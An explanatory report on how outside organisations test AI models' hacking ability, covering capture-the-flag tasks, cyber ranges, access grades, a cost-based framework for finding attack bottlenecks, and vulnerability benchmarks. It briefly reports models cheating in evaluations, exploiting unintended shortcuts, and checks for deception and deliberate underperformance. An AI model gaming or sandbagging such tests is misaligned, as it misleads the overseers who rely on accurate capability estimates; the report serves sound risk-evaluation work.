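# External tests of AI hacking ability and their use in judging cyber risk

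## What external cyber evaluations are and who runs them

An external cyber evaluation is a test of an AI model's hacking ability that an organization other than the model's developer wrote, ran or interpreted. The models are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which can write code, issue commands to a computer and act on the output. Both network defenders and intruders can use these skills, so developers and governments try to find out how much of an attack a model could carry out. Developers consider the results when deciding whether to release a model and under what restrictions. Specialist firms such as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and academic groups do much of the testing.

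AISI has tracked AI hacking ability since 2023. It first questioned chatbots, then set short hacking exercises, and now simulates attacks on whole company networks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises, while the best models of two years earlier could barely finish beginner-level ones. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

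### One intrusion and four kinds of test

Suppose a criminal group wants the unreleased designs of a company that makes insulin pumps. The group begins with reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target's people, machines and weaknesses. It learns from job advertisements which software the company runs, then scans the company's internet addresses and finds a file-transfer server that nobody has updated for a year. The server has a known vulnerability, meaning a flaw that is already public. (A flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about is a zero-day.) The group writes an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants, in this case to run commands on the server. The group now has first access, which it could also have gained with a stolen password and no exploit. The server holds no designs, but an administrator once logged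 in to it and left credentials behind. The group uses these to reach a second machine and then a third, which is called lateral movement. Four days in, it finds the research department's file store and copies the designs. The whole sequence is called an attack chain, and an alert security team could have stopped it at any step.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task usually covers one link, or part of one. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attack should reach it, and the model passes if it recovers the string. Irregular hides random, unguessable strings in a file, in memory or elsewhere in the test environment, so scoring needs no expert judgment. Tests of exploit writing can be narrower still. In *ExploitGym*, a public benchmark, the model gets a flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to produce a working exploit.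 In the pump maker's case, that would be writing the exploit for the file-transfer server after someone had found the server and identified its flaw.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a model can attempt many steps in a row. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Reconnaissance in such a network mostly means mapping machines, since a fictional company has no real staff to look up. Ranges also tend to omit the step of gaining initial access, and AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview covers only networks that an attacker has already entered. In its newest range, Zero Energy, AISI meant to start the models further out, but a configuration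 error let them reach internal systems from the beginning. AISI described the result as "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Whoever builds a CTF task or a range has usually planted the flaws and knows at least one way in. An open-path task has a fixed goal but no planted flaw and no intended route. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a suite of these tasks (a set meant to be reported together). Irregular takes real phones, databases and network services, fixes the goal and the model's starting position, and leaves the route to the model. Some of the tasks cover little more than the exploit, such as a data file that makes the program reading it misbehave. Others run from an incoming text message to a foothold on a phone that survives a restart. Nobody knows beforehand whether a way in exists,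 so a failure may mean that the model is weak or that the target is secure. Ranges can be open-path too. AISI planted no route through the Zero Energy range, for example.

None of these tests includes a human attacker. An uplift study measures how much better people do with the model than without it, at any stage of an attack that researchers can turn into a task. These may well be CTF tasks again. RAND, a US research organisation, gave novices and more technical participants chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to work on a set of CTF tasks.

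### Who wrote it, who ran it, who interpreted it

A test can be external in three ways. An outsider may have written the tasks, may have run them on the model, or may have judged what the results mean, and many evaluations are external in only one of these respects. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the result. A developer that writes its own tasks can miss whatever its staff do not know. Whoever runs the tasks decides how much work goes into elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, and a half-hearted run produces a reassuringly low score. Whoever interprets them decides whether a 40% success rate is alarming. Five arrangements in use divide the work as follows:

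| Evaluation | Author of the tasks | Who ran them | Who interpreted the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's suite in a developer's own testing | Irregular | The developer | The developer |
| Irregular's test of GPT-5 | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular, then OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | AISI | AISI | AISI |
| Cybench, a public academic benchmark | Academic researchers | AI companies | AI companies |
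| Worst-case tests of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, with outside reviewers |

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic as users of the firm's evaluation suite, and Google DeepMind has also used tasks from Pattern Labs. A developer can also borrow just a scoring method. According to Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight*, Anthropic used SOLVE, the firm's framework for scoring the difficulty of vulnerability and exploit tasks, for Claude Opus 4.5. The outside firm may supply only the tasks or the scoring method, while the developer decides how many attempts to make, how hard to push the model and which results to publish.

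OpenAI asked Irregular, an outside firm, to test GPT-5. Irregular ran its own tasks and published its own conclusions, finding the model smarter than its predecessors but too unreliable for attackers to depend on. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reported that this later model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm interpreted these results as evidence that offensive use "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", although no attack on a fully hardened target had succeeded.

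Government institutes often do all three jobs, sometimes with help from other organisations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Institutes also test models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the US and UK institutes and Pattern Labs among its outside testers, and says that assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final launch candidates.

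Running a public benchmark requires no agreement between the parties. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes Cybench as widely adopted by AI companies for testing their own models. Developers and government bodies can also use the same public benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write complete exploits for flaws it is given. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had run ExploitBench on a Chinese model some weeks earlier.

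For gpt-oss, outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's tests rather than running their own. OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could retrain the model into a dangerous biological or cyber tool, and it did the retraining itself because few outsiders had the infrastructure. Over several weeks, the assessors examined the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected others, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI's later guide, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), uses "evaluation" only for a particular test and "assessment" for the broader judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews. Anyone commissioning outside work should settle which of the two the contract covers.

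### What evaluators can see, and why developers let them in

A released model usually refuses to help with an attack, so testing it may measure its refusals rather than its hacking ability. OpenAI gives outside evaluators early versions of its models, and cybersecurity evaluators have tested them with safeguards on and off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also describes testing both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Government evaluators can get deeper access. For work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and "helpful-only" variants of its models, which have certain guardrails removed. A university group with no such agreement can test only what any customer can buy, unless the developer has published the model's weights.

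Some evaluators also see a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has shared these traces with METR and Apollo, two research organisations that look for deception and deliberate underperformance, among other things. In a cyber test, the traces can show whether a model that failed was unable to do the task or declined to do it.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts model access into three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its output, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. Developers often grant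 only black-box access, though this can include a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators who must wait for the public release are worse off, because guardrails may hide what the model can do and usage limits may prevent them from running enough tests for statistically reliable results.

Evaluators also have limited time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments they describe exceed 20 working days. Short testing periods are a bigger problem for long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so only three such runs would fit in a week one after another. An evaluator with only a week has to run many copies at once or settle for a smaller test.

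Developers accept the inconvenience of outside testing partly because it gives them access to expertise. A firm that specialises in building attacks and defences knows things that a model developer's staff may not, and a state institute can draw on secret intelligence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees particular value in outside assessment when the work is classified or highly specialised, or when a model nears a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July 2026 that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

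External evaluators can also offer private tasks. A model may have seen a public exercise and its solution in training, a problem known as contamination, so Irregular writes most of its tasks in-house and does not publish them. Outside assessments can also be more credible, because a developer has an interest in finding its own product safe. OpenAI describes them as a protection against self-confirmation, though it pays many of its assessors and reviews what they publish.

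### Ability, usefulness and expected harm

Even a well-run test with full access measures only what the model can do under the conditions of the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a success as a lower bound on the model's ability, though how far that ability carries over to other settings is unclear. A failure is weaker evidence, since better software around the model or a larger budget might have led to success. On AISI's ranges, Mythos Preview was still improving at the highest budget AISI tried, 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes).

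How much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill and on the form in which they get the model. A model that writes routine exploits helps a beginner who is stuck at that step far more than a crew that already writes its own. RAND's participants struggled with the CTF tasks even with eight hours and a chatbot. They almost never solved the harder ones and showed no statistically significant uplift. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same tasks to newer Claude models inside Claude Code, a scaffold (software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act). The agent solved every task in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. Both the models and the software had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The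 retest also didn't compare people with and without the agent. But these tasks are now within reach of a novice who can install Claude Code.

In its simplest form, expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average loss from a success, added up over the different kinds of attacker. A model's contribution is the difference between that sum with the model and without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 100 attempts a year on companies like the pump maker and two succeed. A model that makes attacks cheaper might raise the number of attempts to 300 and the success rate to 3%, which gives nine intrusions instead of two. A capability test mainly helps estimate the success rate, and only if real targets resemble the test. Its cost figures offer a rough indication of the number of attempts. Estimating the loss per intrusion requires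 other evidence. So does estimating the effect of defenders using the same models, which, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, tests of attack alone leave out.

Zero Energy shows how much the three quantities can differ. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion. That is strong evidence of ability. However, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also tested them without safeguards, and most attackers cannot obtain models in that form. No security team was watching the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as cautioning that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Help Net Security reports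 that he still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves. He based that estimate on the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds in such networks, which a range cannot measure.

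## Choosing what to test from the way attacks unfold

No test suite can cover every technique an intruder might use, so its builders have to choose. They usually start with a threat model, a description of who might attack, why and how. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member company has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum advises these companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws and techniques used, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and then to look for the stages where a model's help would matter most.

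In March 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a worked version of this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collect a set of typical attacks, find the steps that take attackers the most resources, design test tasks around those steps, and estimate how much a model reduces the resources needed. They tried the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

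### Two maps of an attack

The framework bases its outline of an attack on the seven-stage Cyberattack Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In the case of the insulin-pump maker, reading job advertisements and scanning addresses is reconnaissance. Writing the exploit is weaponization, sending it to the file-transfer server is delivery, and exploitation happens when it takes effect. Installation gives the group a lasting foothold, command and control lets it operate the compromised machines from outside, and copying the designs belongs to the final stage, actions on objectives.

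MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed attacker behaviour, is much more detailed. Its matrix lists attackers' goals, called tactics, such as initial access, and the techniques they use to reach them, such as emailing a malicious attachment. An evaluator can label each task in a suite with the techniques it requires and see which parts of the matrix the suite does not cover.

Lateral movement is a tactic in ATT&CK but has no stage of its own in the seven-stage chain, although the pump maker's attackers spent much of their four days on it. Rodriguez and colleagues list the exploitation of remote services, a common way to get from one machine to the next, under installation. A buyer who reads that installation was covered should therefore ask whether the tasks test a foothold on one machine or movement between several.

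### The cost argument

Defenders can't work out what to do from a model's score on a hacking exercise. Learning that a model has become good at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) does little to help a hospital decide where to spend its security budget. Rodriguez and colleagues propose instead measuring how much AI reduces the time, money and skill that an attack requires. They argue that the main danger from advanced AI is that it makes stages of an attack easier that used to be slow or expensive, or that needed rare skill. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, for example, and such demands have largely limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

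Cost also determines which victims are worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) describes a criminal who wants the largest total profit from many victims and doesn't care which ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in at a dental practice brings in $5,000. An attempt that takes $4,000 of skilled labour and works half the time loses money on average. An AI agent that costs $50 per attempt makes a profit if it succeeds more than once in a hundred tries. Unreliability like that found by Irregular in GPT-5 therefore protects the dental practice much less than it protects a bank, where a failed attempt may alert the security team.

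Rodriguez and colleagues borrow an idea from inflation statistics to track the cost of attacks over time. A statistics office prices the same basket of goods at intervals and gives more weight to those on which households spend more. The framework's basket contains typical attacks, and evaluators would recalculate their cost as models improve. Stages that account for more of an attack's cost likewise get more weight. If a stage makes up a share *s* of the attack's cost, and a model cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction *r*, the whole attack becomes cheaper by the fraction *s* × *r*. Adding these products over all the stages gives the total saving.

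### Filling the basket

Google's Threat Intelligence Group catalogued over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. The catalogue covers the use of Gemini by known hacking groups that security companies call advanced persistent threats, many of which work for governments. Some users asked about published vulnerabilities or a target organisation's staff. Others wanted help encrypting malware, writing more persuasive fraudulent emails or finding sensitive documents in a large store of files.

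Rodriguez and colleagues combined these records with databases of past incidents and picked attack types that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They ended up with seven:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving up access;
- malware, including ransomware;
- denial of service, which overloads a system until it stops working;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties;
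- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website's input fields;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people open.

The researchers chose attacks partly because AI seemed likely to help with them, so a fall in the price of this basket wouldn't mean that cybercrime in general had become cheaper by the same amount. This bias is reasonable when choosing test tasks, because a test suite should focus on attacks where AI is likely to increase the risk.

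### Finding the expensive stages

A bottleneck is a stage of an attack that seriously hinders the attacker. To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues drew on detailed reconstructions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had made of real break-ins. They then checked their list by surveying ten offensive security experts from Google.

The survey used 13 exceptionally high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each stage. They assumed the attacker was a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI. Two experts independently estimated each of seven attacks. One expert estimated each of the other six, and a second reviewed the estimates. The researchers priced labour at $500,000 a year and counted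 a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

The last column of the table counts the techniques that Rodriguez and colleagues list as representative of their test suite.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Techniques listed for the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | 5 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | 4 |
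| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | 8 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | 3 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | 4 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | 4 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. On these figures, a model that halved the cost of weaponization would cut the cost of the average attack by 18%, while one that made installation free would cut it by 3%. Even free weaponization would leave 64% of the cost. The cost of an attack would therefore collapse only if a model helped at several stages, and a suite that tests only exploit writing can't detect that.

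A single attack can change the averages a lot, though. The actions-on-objectives stage cost $525,000 on average, but without SolarWinds, a long espionage campaign, the average falls to $16,500 and the stage's share falls from 17.6% to 11%. The bottlenecks also differ by type of attack, and were spread more evenly over the stages in large data breaches than in other types.

The results also depend on which attacker the survey assumes. A stage that takes a Google expert two days may be impossible for a beginner on any budget, but the survey would still record it as low-cost. The cost shares are therefore useful for judging whether AI saves a skilled team time and money. Testing whether AI lets novices do what they couldn't do before would require repeating the survey with a novice in mind, which would probably reveal different bottlenecks.

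### The test of Gemini 2.0 Flash

Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 CTF tasks from the private library of Pattern Labs, now Irregular. Some asked the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. Others required it to act without setting off detection software, or to reach a broader goal in a small simulated network. The model had 30 interactions per task, each limited to one shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). It passed if the flag appeared in its command, in the command's output or in its own text. The researchers used both their own scaffold and one from Pattern Labs, to see whether the findings held in both.

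Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 tasks. It passed both strawman tasks, which only check that a model can follow instructions, and 4 of 8 easy ones. It solved 4 of 28 medium tasks, which need several steps, and 1 of 12 hard ones, which can challenge experienced practitioners. Simple syntax errors ruined many attempts, especially in long tasks. The model also used generic strategies or kept trying small variations on approaches that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at that point mainly added speed and scale.

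They also reported success rates for four groups of skills: 40% for operational security (staying hidden and hard to trace), 30% for malware development, 11.11% for information gathering and reconnaissance, and 6.25% for vulnerability exploitation. There were too few tasks to conclude from these rates that AI helps most with hiding and least with exploitation.

The percentages fit 6 of 15 tasks, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to exactly 11 of 50. This reconstruction assumes that each task belongs to only one group, which the published description doesn't guarantee. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for these counts, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample. The two columns on the right multiply each success rate by the cost share of the stage where the skill would mainly be used. This crudely treats a 40% success rate as a 40% saving, but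 some such step is needed to get from test scores to costs.

| Skill group | Tasks solved (reconstructed) | 95% interval | Stage assumed, with its share of cost | Saving on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 6 of 15 | 20–64% | Installation, command and control: 9.6% | 3.8% (1.9–6.2%) |
| Malware development | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Weaponization: 35.9% | 10.8% (3.9–21.7%) |
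| Reconnaissance | 1 of 9 | 2–44% | Reconnaissance: 19.2% | 2.1% (0.4–8.4%) |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 1 of 16 | 1–28% | Weaponization: 35.9% | 2.2% (0.4–10.2%) |

Operational security ranks first by success rate, but malware development ranks first by savings because weaponization costs much more than the stages where hiding matters. Neither ranking is reliable. All four ranges of savings overlap, and they leave out the uncertainty in the cost shares. One more success in reconnaissance and one fewer in malware development would have changed their success rates to 22% and 20% and reversed their order. Only the gap in success rates between operational security and vulnerability exploitation looks like more than chance. If the model were equally good at both, a gap at least that unlikely would occur about 4% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Because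 there are six pairs of groups to compare, one such result is weak evidence.

The assignment of skills to stages is also debatable. The table counts exploit development as part of weaponization, but it could instead count as part of exploitation, which has a cost share of 9.8%. Moving it there would cut the saving from 2.2% to 0.6%. Task difficulty further complicates the comparison, because the model solved 6 of the 10 strawman and easy tasks but only 5 of the 40 harder ones. It would therefore have scored better on a group with more easy tasks, whatever skill the group tested.

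Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from these results that evaluators were neglecting evasion and persistence (keeping access once inside), where AI showed promise. The data justify building more tasks of that kind, but not moving effort away from exploit development. AI rarely succeeded there, yet even a modest improvement would save attackers a lot.

A suite meant to rank bottlenecks needs far more tasks per skill. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 20% one at the usual standards of confidence takes roughly 80 tasks per group, or over 300 for four groups. A buyer with a budget for 50 tasks would learn more by concentrating them on one or two stages, or by testing only whether the model can do anything useful at each stage, without ranking the stages.

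### From single bottlenecks to whole attacks

Google has kept the approach but replaced most of the test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a "key skills" benchmark based on the 2025 framework. Its first version has 50 tasks, 12 of them hard, as in the original test. The skill groups are now reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security, so the old percentages by group can't be compared directly with new ones. Google retired its other cyber evaluations because they added little to this one.

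Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models and 1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both tasks because they decided the model could probably have solved them in the intended way.

Part of the rise comes from more generous testing. Google DeepMind counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it allowed 10 to 30 attempts for the 2.0 models and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 33% chance of solving a task within 20 attempts and a 78% chance within 75. Gemini 3 Pro also had longer runs and extra tools, including web search. Google says the results aren't strictly comparable across models and that it cares more about measuring the newest ones accurately.

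Whether it is fair to allow 75 attempts depends on the stage of the attack. An attacker writing an exploit on a private machine can fail 74 times and lose only computing time, but each failure inside a company network gives someone a chance to notice. Readers can judge both situations if a report also gives the success rate per attempt.

The second version of the benchmark has 13 tasks that simulate whole attacks, such as reconnaissance followed by an exploit, a search of the network and another exploit. The tasks cover all seven attack types from the original basket. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google therefore concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level for cyber risk, though it had reached the alert threshold, a warning line set below that level. Google defines the critical level as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected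 harm.

The cost argument casts some doubt on this conclusion. A criminal group with some skilled members doesn't need a model that can run an entire attack. If the model does the expensive stages and people do the rest, the attack is already cheaper, and the hard tasks in the first version were built to represent those stages. The scores of 11 of 12 on single stages and 0 of 13 on whole attacks have two possible explanations. The model's skills may fail in more realistic settings, which would support Google's conclusion. Or the model may do most stages well and get stuck on one that a person could handle, which would undermine it. Scores for each stage of the 13 attacks would show which explanation is right, and buyers of end-to-end tests should insist on them.

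The result of zero is also a year old, and newer models have since taken over AISI's hardest range. Google's later verdicts have changed less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card from February, reports that the model has stronger cyber skills than Gemini 3 Pro but again falls between the alert threshold and the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a card from August, gives the same verdict for that model. Neither card includes task counts, so readers can't tell how close the models came to the critical level.

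The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes one result that bears directly on cost. Google DeepMind tested the model in Deep Think mode, which spends more computing on reasoning. The model did considerably worse in this mode than without it once the price of the computing was included, and it showed no sign of greater ability even with large amounts of computing. A table of tasks solved would not show the difference in price, which would matter to an attacker on a budget.

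### Weak points in the threat data

The 12,000 records come from attackers whom Google detected using its models. They contain little evidence about attackers who used another company's model, ran an open-weight model on their own computers or passed for ordinary customers. Careful attackers are the most likely to escape notice, so the skills they use are probably underrepresented in the records.

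The logs also reflect what models could do before the spring of 2025. People mostly ask a tool for things they think it can do, so logs from a period of weaker models will be full of research questions and small scripts. If newer models can carry out long intrusions by themselves, attackers will ask for that, and a test suite weighted by the old requests would give too little weight to long intrusions.

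The records are good evidence of where attackers want help, but not of how much they get. Someone who asks a model about a published vulnerability may get a wrong answer, a refusal or something that a search engine would have found as quickly. Judging how much the model helped requires evidence from actual intrusions.

A fixed basket of goods is an imperfect measure of inflation because it misses shoppers buying more of whatever gets cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in the same way and plan to keep updating their basket of attacks, but each update makes comparison with earlier years harder. A basket of past attacks also leaves out attacks that nobody used to bother with. The 13 surveyed cases were all spectacular, whereas Zhuo and colleagues worry about tailored attacks on thousands of small or obscure systems that were never worth an expert's time.

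The last step of the framework is the least developed. Rodriguez and colleagues call for a "cost differential score" built from completion times, success rates, the expertise still required and how easily the model can repeat a task on other targets. Their published test reports success rates and a colour-coded map of possible cost reductions for six types of attack at each of their seven stages. The map's 42 combinations draw on 50 tasks in four skill groups, so many of the colours must rest on expert judgement about what a result in one setting means for another. The map can help defenders decide where to look first, but it does not measure how much cheaper attacks have become.

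### Stages that suites still cover thinly

The technique counts in the cost table suggest a mismatch between the suite's coverage and the estimated costs. Exploitation accounts for 8 of the suite's 32 listed techniques and about a tenth of the estimated cost, while weaponization accounts for 4 techniques and more than a third of the cost. The count is a rough measure of coverage, because a technique may appear in one task or in ten, but it shows why an evaluator should compare coverage with cost before ordering more tasks.

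Public benchmarks cover the stages of an attack less evenly. Zhuo and colleagues reviewed widely used ones in early 2026 and found that none covered command and control or exploit chaining, which combines several flaws when none is enough alone. These benchmarks test attack generation, CTF skills, and finding, triggering and repairing flaws. Private suites fill some of the gaps. For example, the Pattern Labs tasks included tunneling traffic out of a network.

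Other gaps are harder to close because the tests would need to include people. Phishing was one of the seven attack types in the basket, but whether a message works depends on the employee who receives it, and few suites include employees. Reconnaissance tasks mostly involve machines for the same reason. A test of staying hidden means little without a defender who is looking, and detection software in a CTF task is a poor substitute for an analyst who notices that an account has logged in at three in the morning.

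The end of the attack also gets little attention. AISI's range The Last Ones stops once the attacker controls the network. An extortion gang or a spy service would then have to work out which files are worth taking and get them out unnoticed. In the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, this final stage, called actions on objectives, accounted for 11% of the cost even with SolarWinds excluded, more than exploitation did.

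An ATT&CK matrix can conceal these gaps if the evaluator ticks off every technique that appears in the suite. One easy task with no defender present gets the same tick as twenty hard ones on a monitored network. A more useful map records, for each technique, how many tasks require it, how hard they are and whether a defender was trying to stop the model. It should also leave untested cells blank, so that readers don't mistake a missing test for a failure by the model.

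## Building tests of vulnerability discovery and exploit development

Before the hackers who attacked the insulin-pump maker could run commands on the file-transfer server, somebody had to find the flaw, work out which input triggers it, and turn that input into an exploit. A test builder can leave all of this to the model or do most of it in advance. The builder also must choose where the flaw comes from, which affects how much anyone can conclude when the model fails.

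### Planted, known and unknown flaws

Test builders who plant a flaw know that the task can be solved and roughly how hard it is, so they can learn from a model's failures as well as its successes. But planted flaws are usually in small programs written for the test, and a model that does well on them may do poorly on a program with a million lines of code.

Tests built from known vulnerabilities use real, full-size software. The public record usually describes the flaw and often includes the fix, which shows which lines were wrong. The test builder can give the model this information or withhold it, depending on the skill being tested. The drawback is contamination. The model may have seen the flaw or its fix in training, so a success can reflect recall as well as reasoning.

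Testing models on unknown flaws largely removes that problem, but evaluators can't be sure there is a flaw to find. Irregular points out that a planted or documented flaw lets evaluators set both an upper and a lower bound on a model's ability. They can't set the upper bound if they don't know whether the task is possible.

The label "zero-day" can mislead because evaluators use it in two ways. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks built on critical flaws in real web applications, taken from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities known as CVE. According to *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), the model receives information about the flaw in the benchmark's one-day setting and must locate the flaw itself in the zero-day setting. The flaws are public in both settings, so "zero-day" describes only what the evaluator told the model. In a FrontierCyber report, it means that the software's maker didn't know about the flaw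 either. Only this second kind of result shows that a model can find new flaws.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

Cybench consists of 40 professional-level CTF tasks from recent hacking competitions. Evaluators can guide the model through subtasks, but the scores that Irregular cites come from unguided runs, in which only the final flag counts. A correct flag doesn't show whether the model cheated to get it, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in 2026.

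Competition tasks are public, and so are many of their solutions. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a private alternative called Atomic Tasks. Each one tests a single basic skill, such as analysing a cipher, exploiting a compiled program or taking apart a network protocol. Irregular builds the hard tier with SOLVE, its difficulty framework. A hard task may require the model to combine several flaws or reverse engineer an undocumented protocol. The suite, which Irregular now calls Atomic Challenges, has 22 tasks divided among network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion.

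AISI sorts its CTF tasks into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. For recent models, AISI averages five attempts per task. Each attempt can use up to 2.5 million tokens in the two lower tiers and 50 million in the two upper ones. AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in its "narrow suite", which covers skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that people were timed on over a third of these tasks, and that the other times are expert estimates, which may be too high or too low.

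AISI has published two figures for Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks: 73% in its evaluation of that model and 68.6% in its later evaluation of GPT-5.5. The reason for the difference is unclear. The newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) that AISI received between its reports on Mythos Preview had stronger cyber results, so it wouldn't explain a lower score. Chance could easily account for the gap. If the tier had, for illustration, 20 tasks with five attempts at each, the two figures would differ by four or five successes out of 100. Adding or removing a few tasks could also produce a gap of this size. Both figures are best treated as "about 70%", and neither is a good basis for ranking Mythos Preview against a rival.

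### Reproducing a known vulnerability

*CyberGym* (2025) tests models on 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 real software projects instead of on competition exercises. The model gets a project's code and a text description of the flaw, and must produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. Many of the flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds random and malformed inputs to open-source programs and records the inputs that make the programs fail. OSS-Fuzz supplies a triggering input and a repair for each flaw, so the evaluator knows the task is possible.

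In most cases, an AI proves it has found the flaw by crashing the program. The programs contain extra checks that stop them as soon as they misuse memory, so success is easy to detect automatically. Finding the right function without triggering the flaw earns no credit.

Running CyberGym also uncovered 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete repairs. A model trying to trigger one flaw can accidentally trigger another, and an input that still crashes the repaired program shows that the repair was incomplete. Operators therefore need a plan for reporting new flaws to the software's makers, even when a test is built on known ones.

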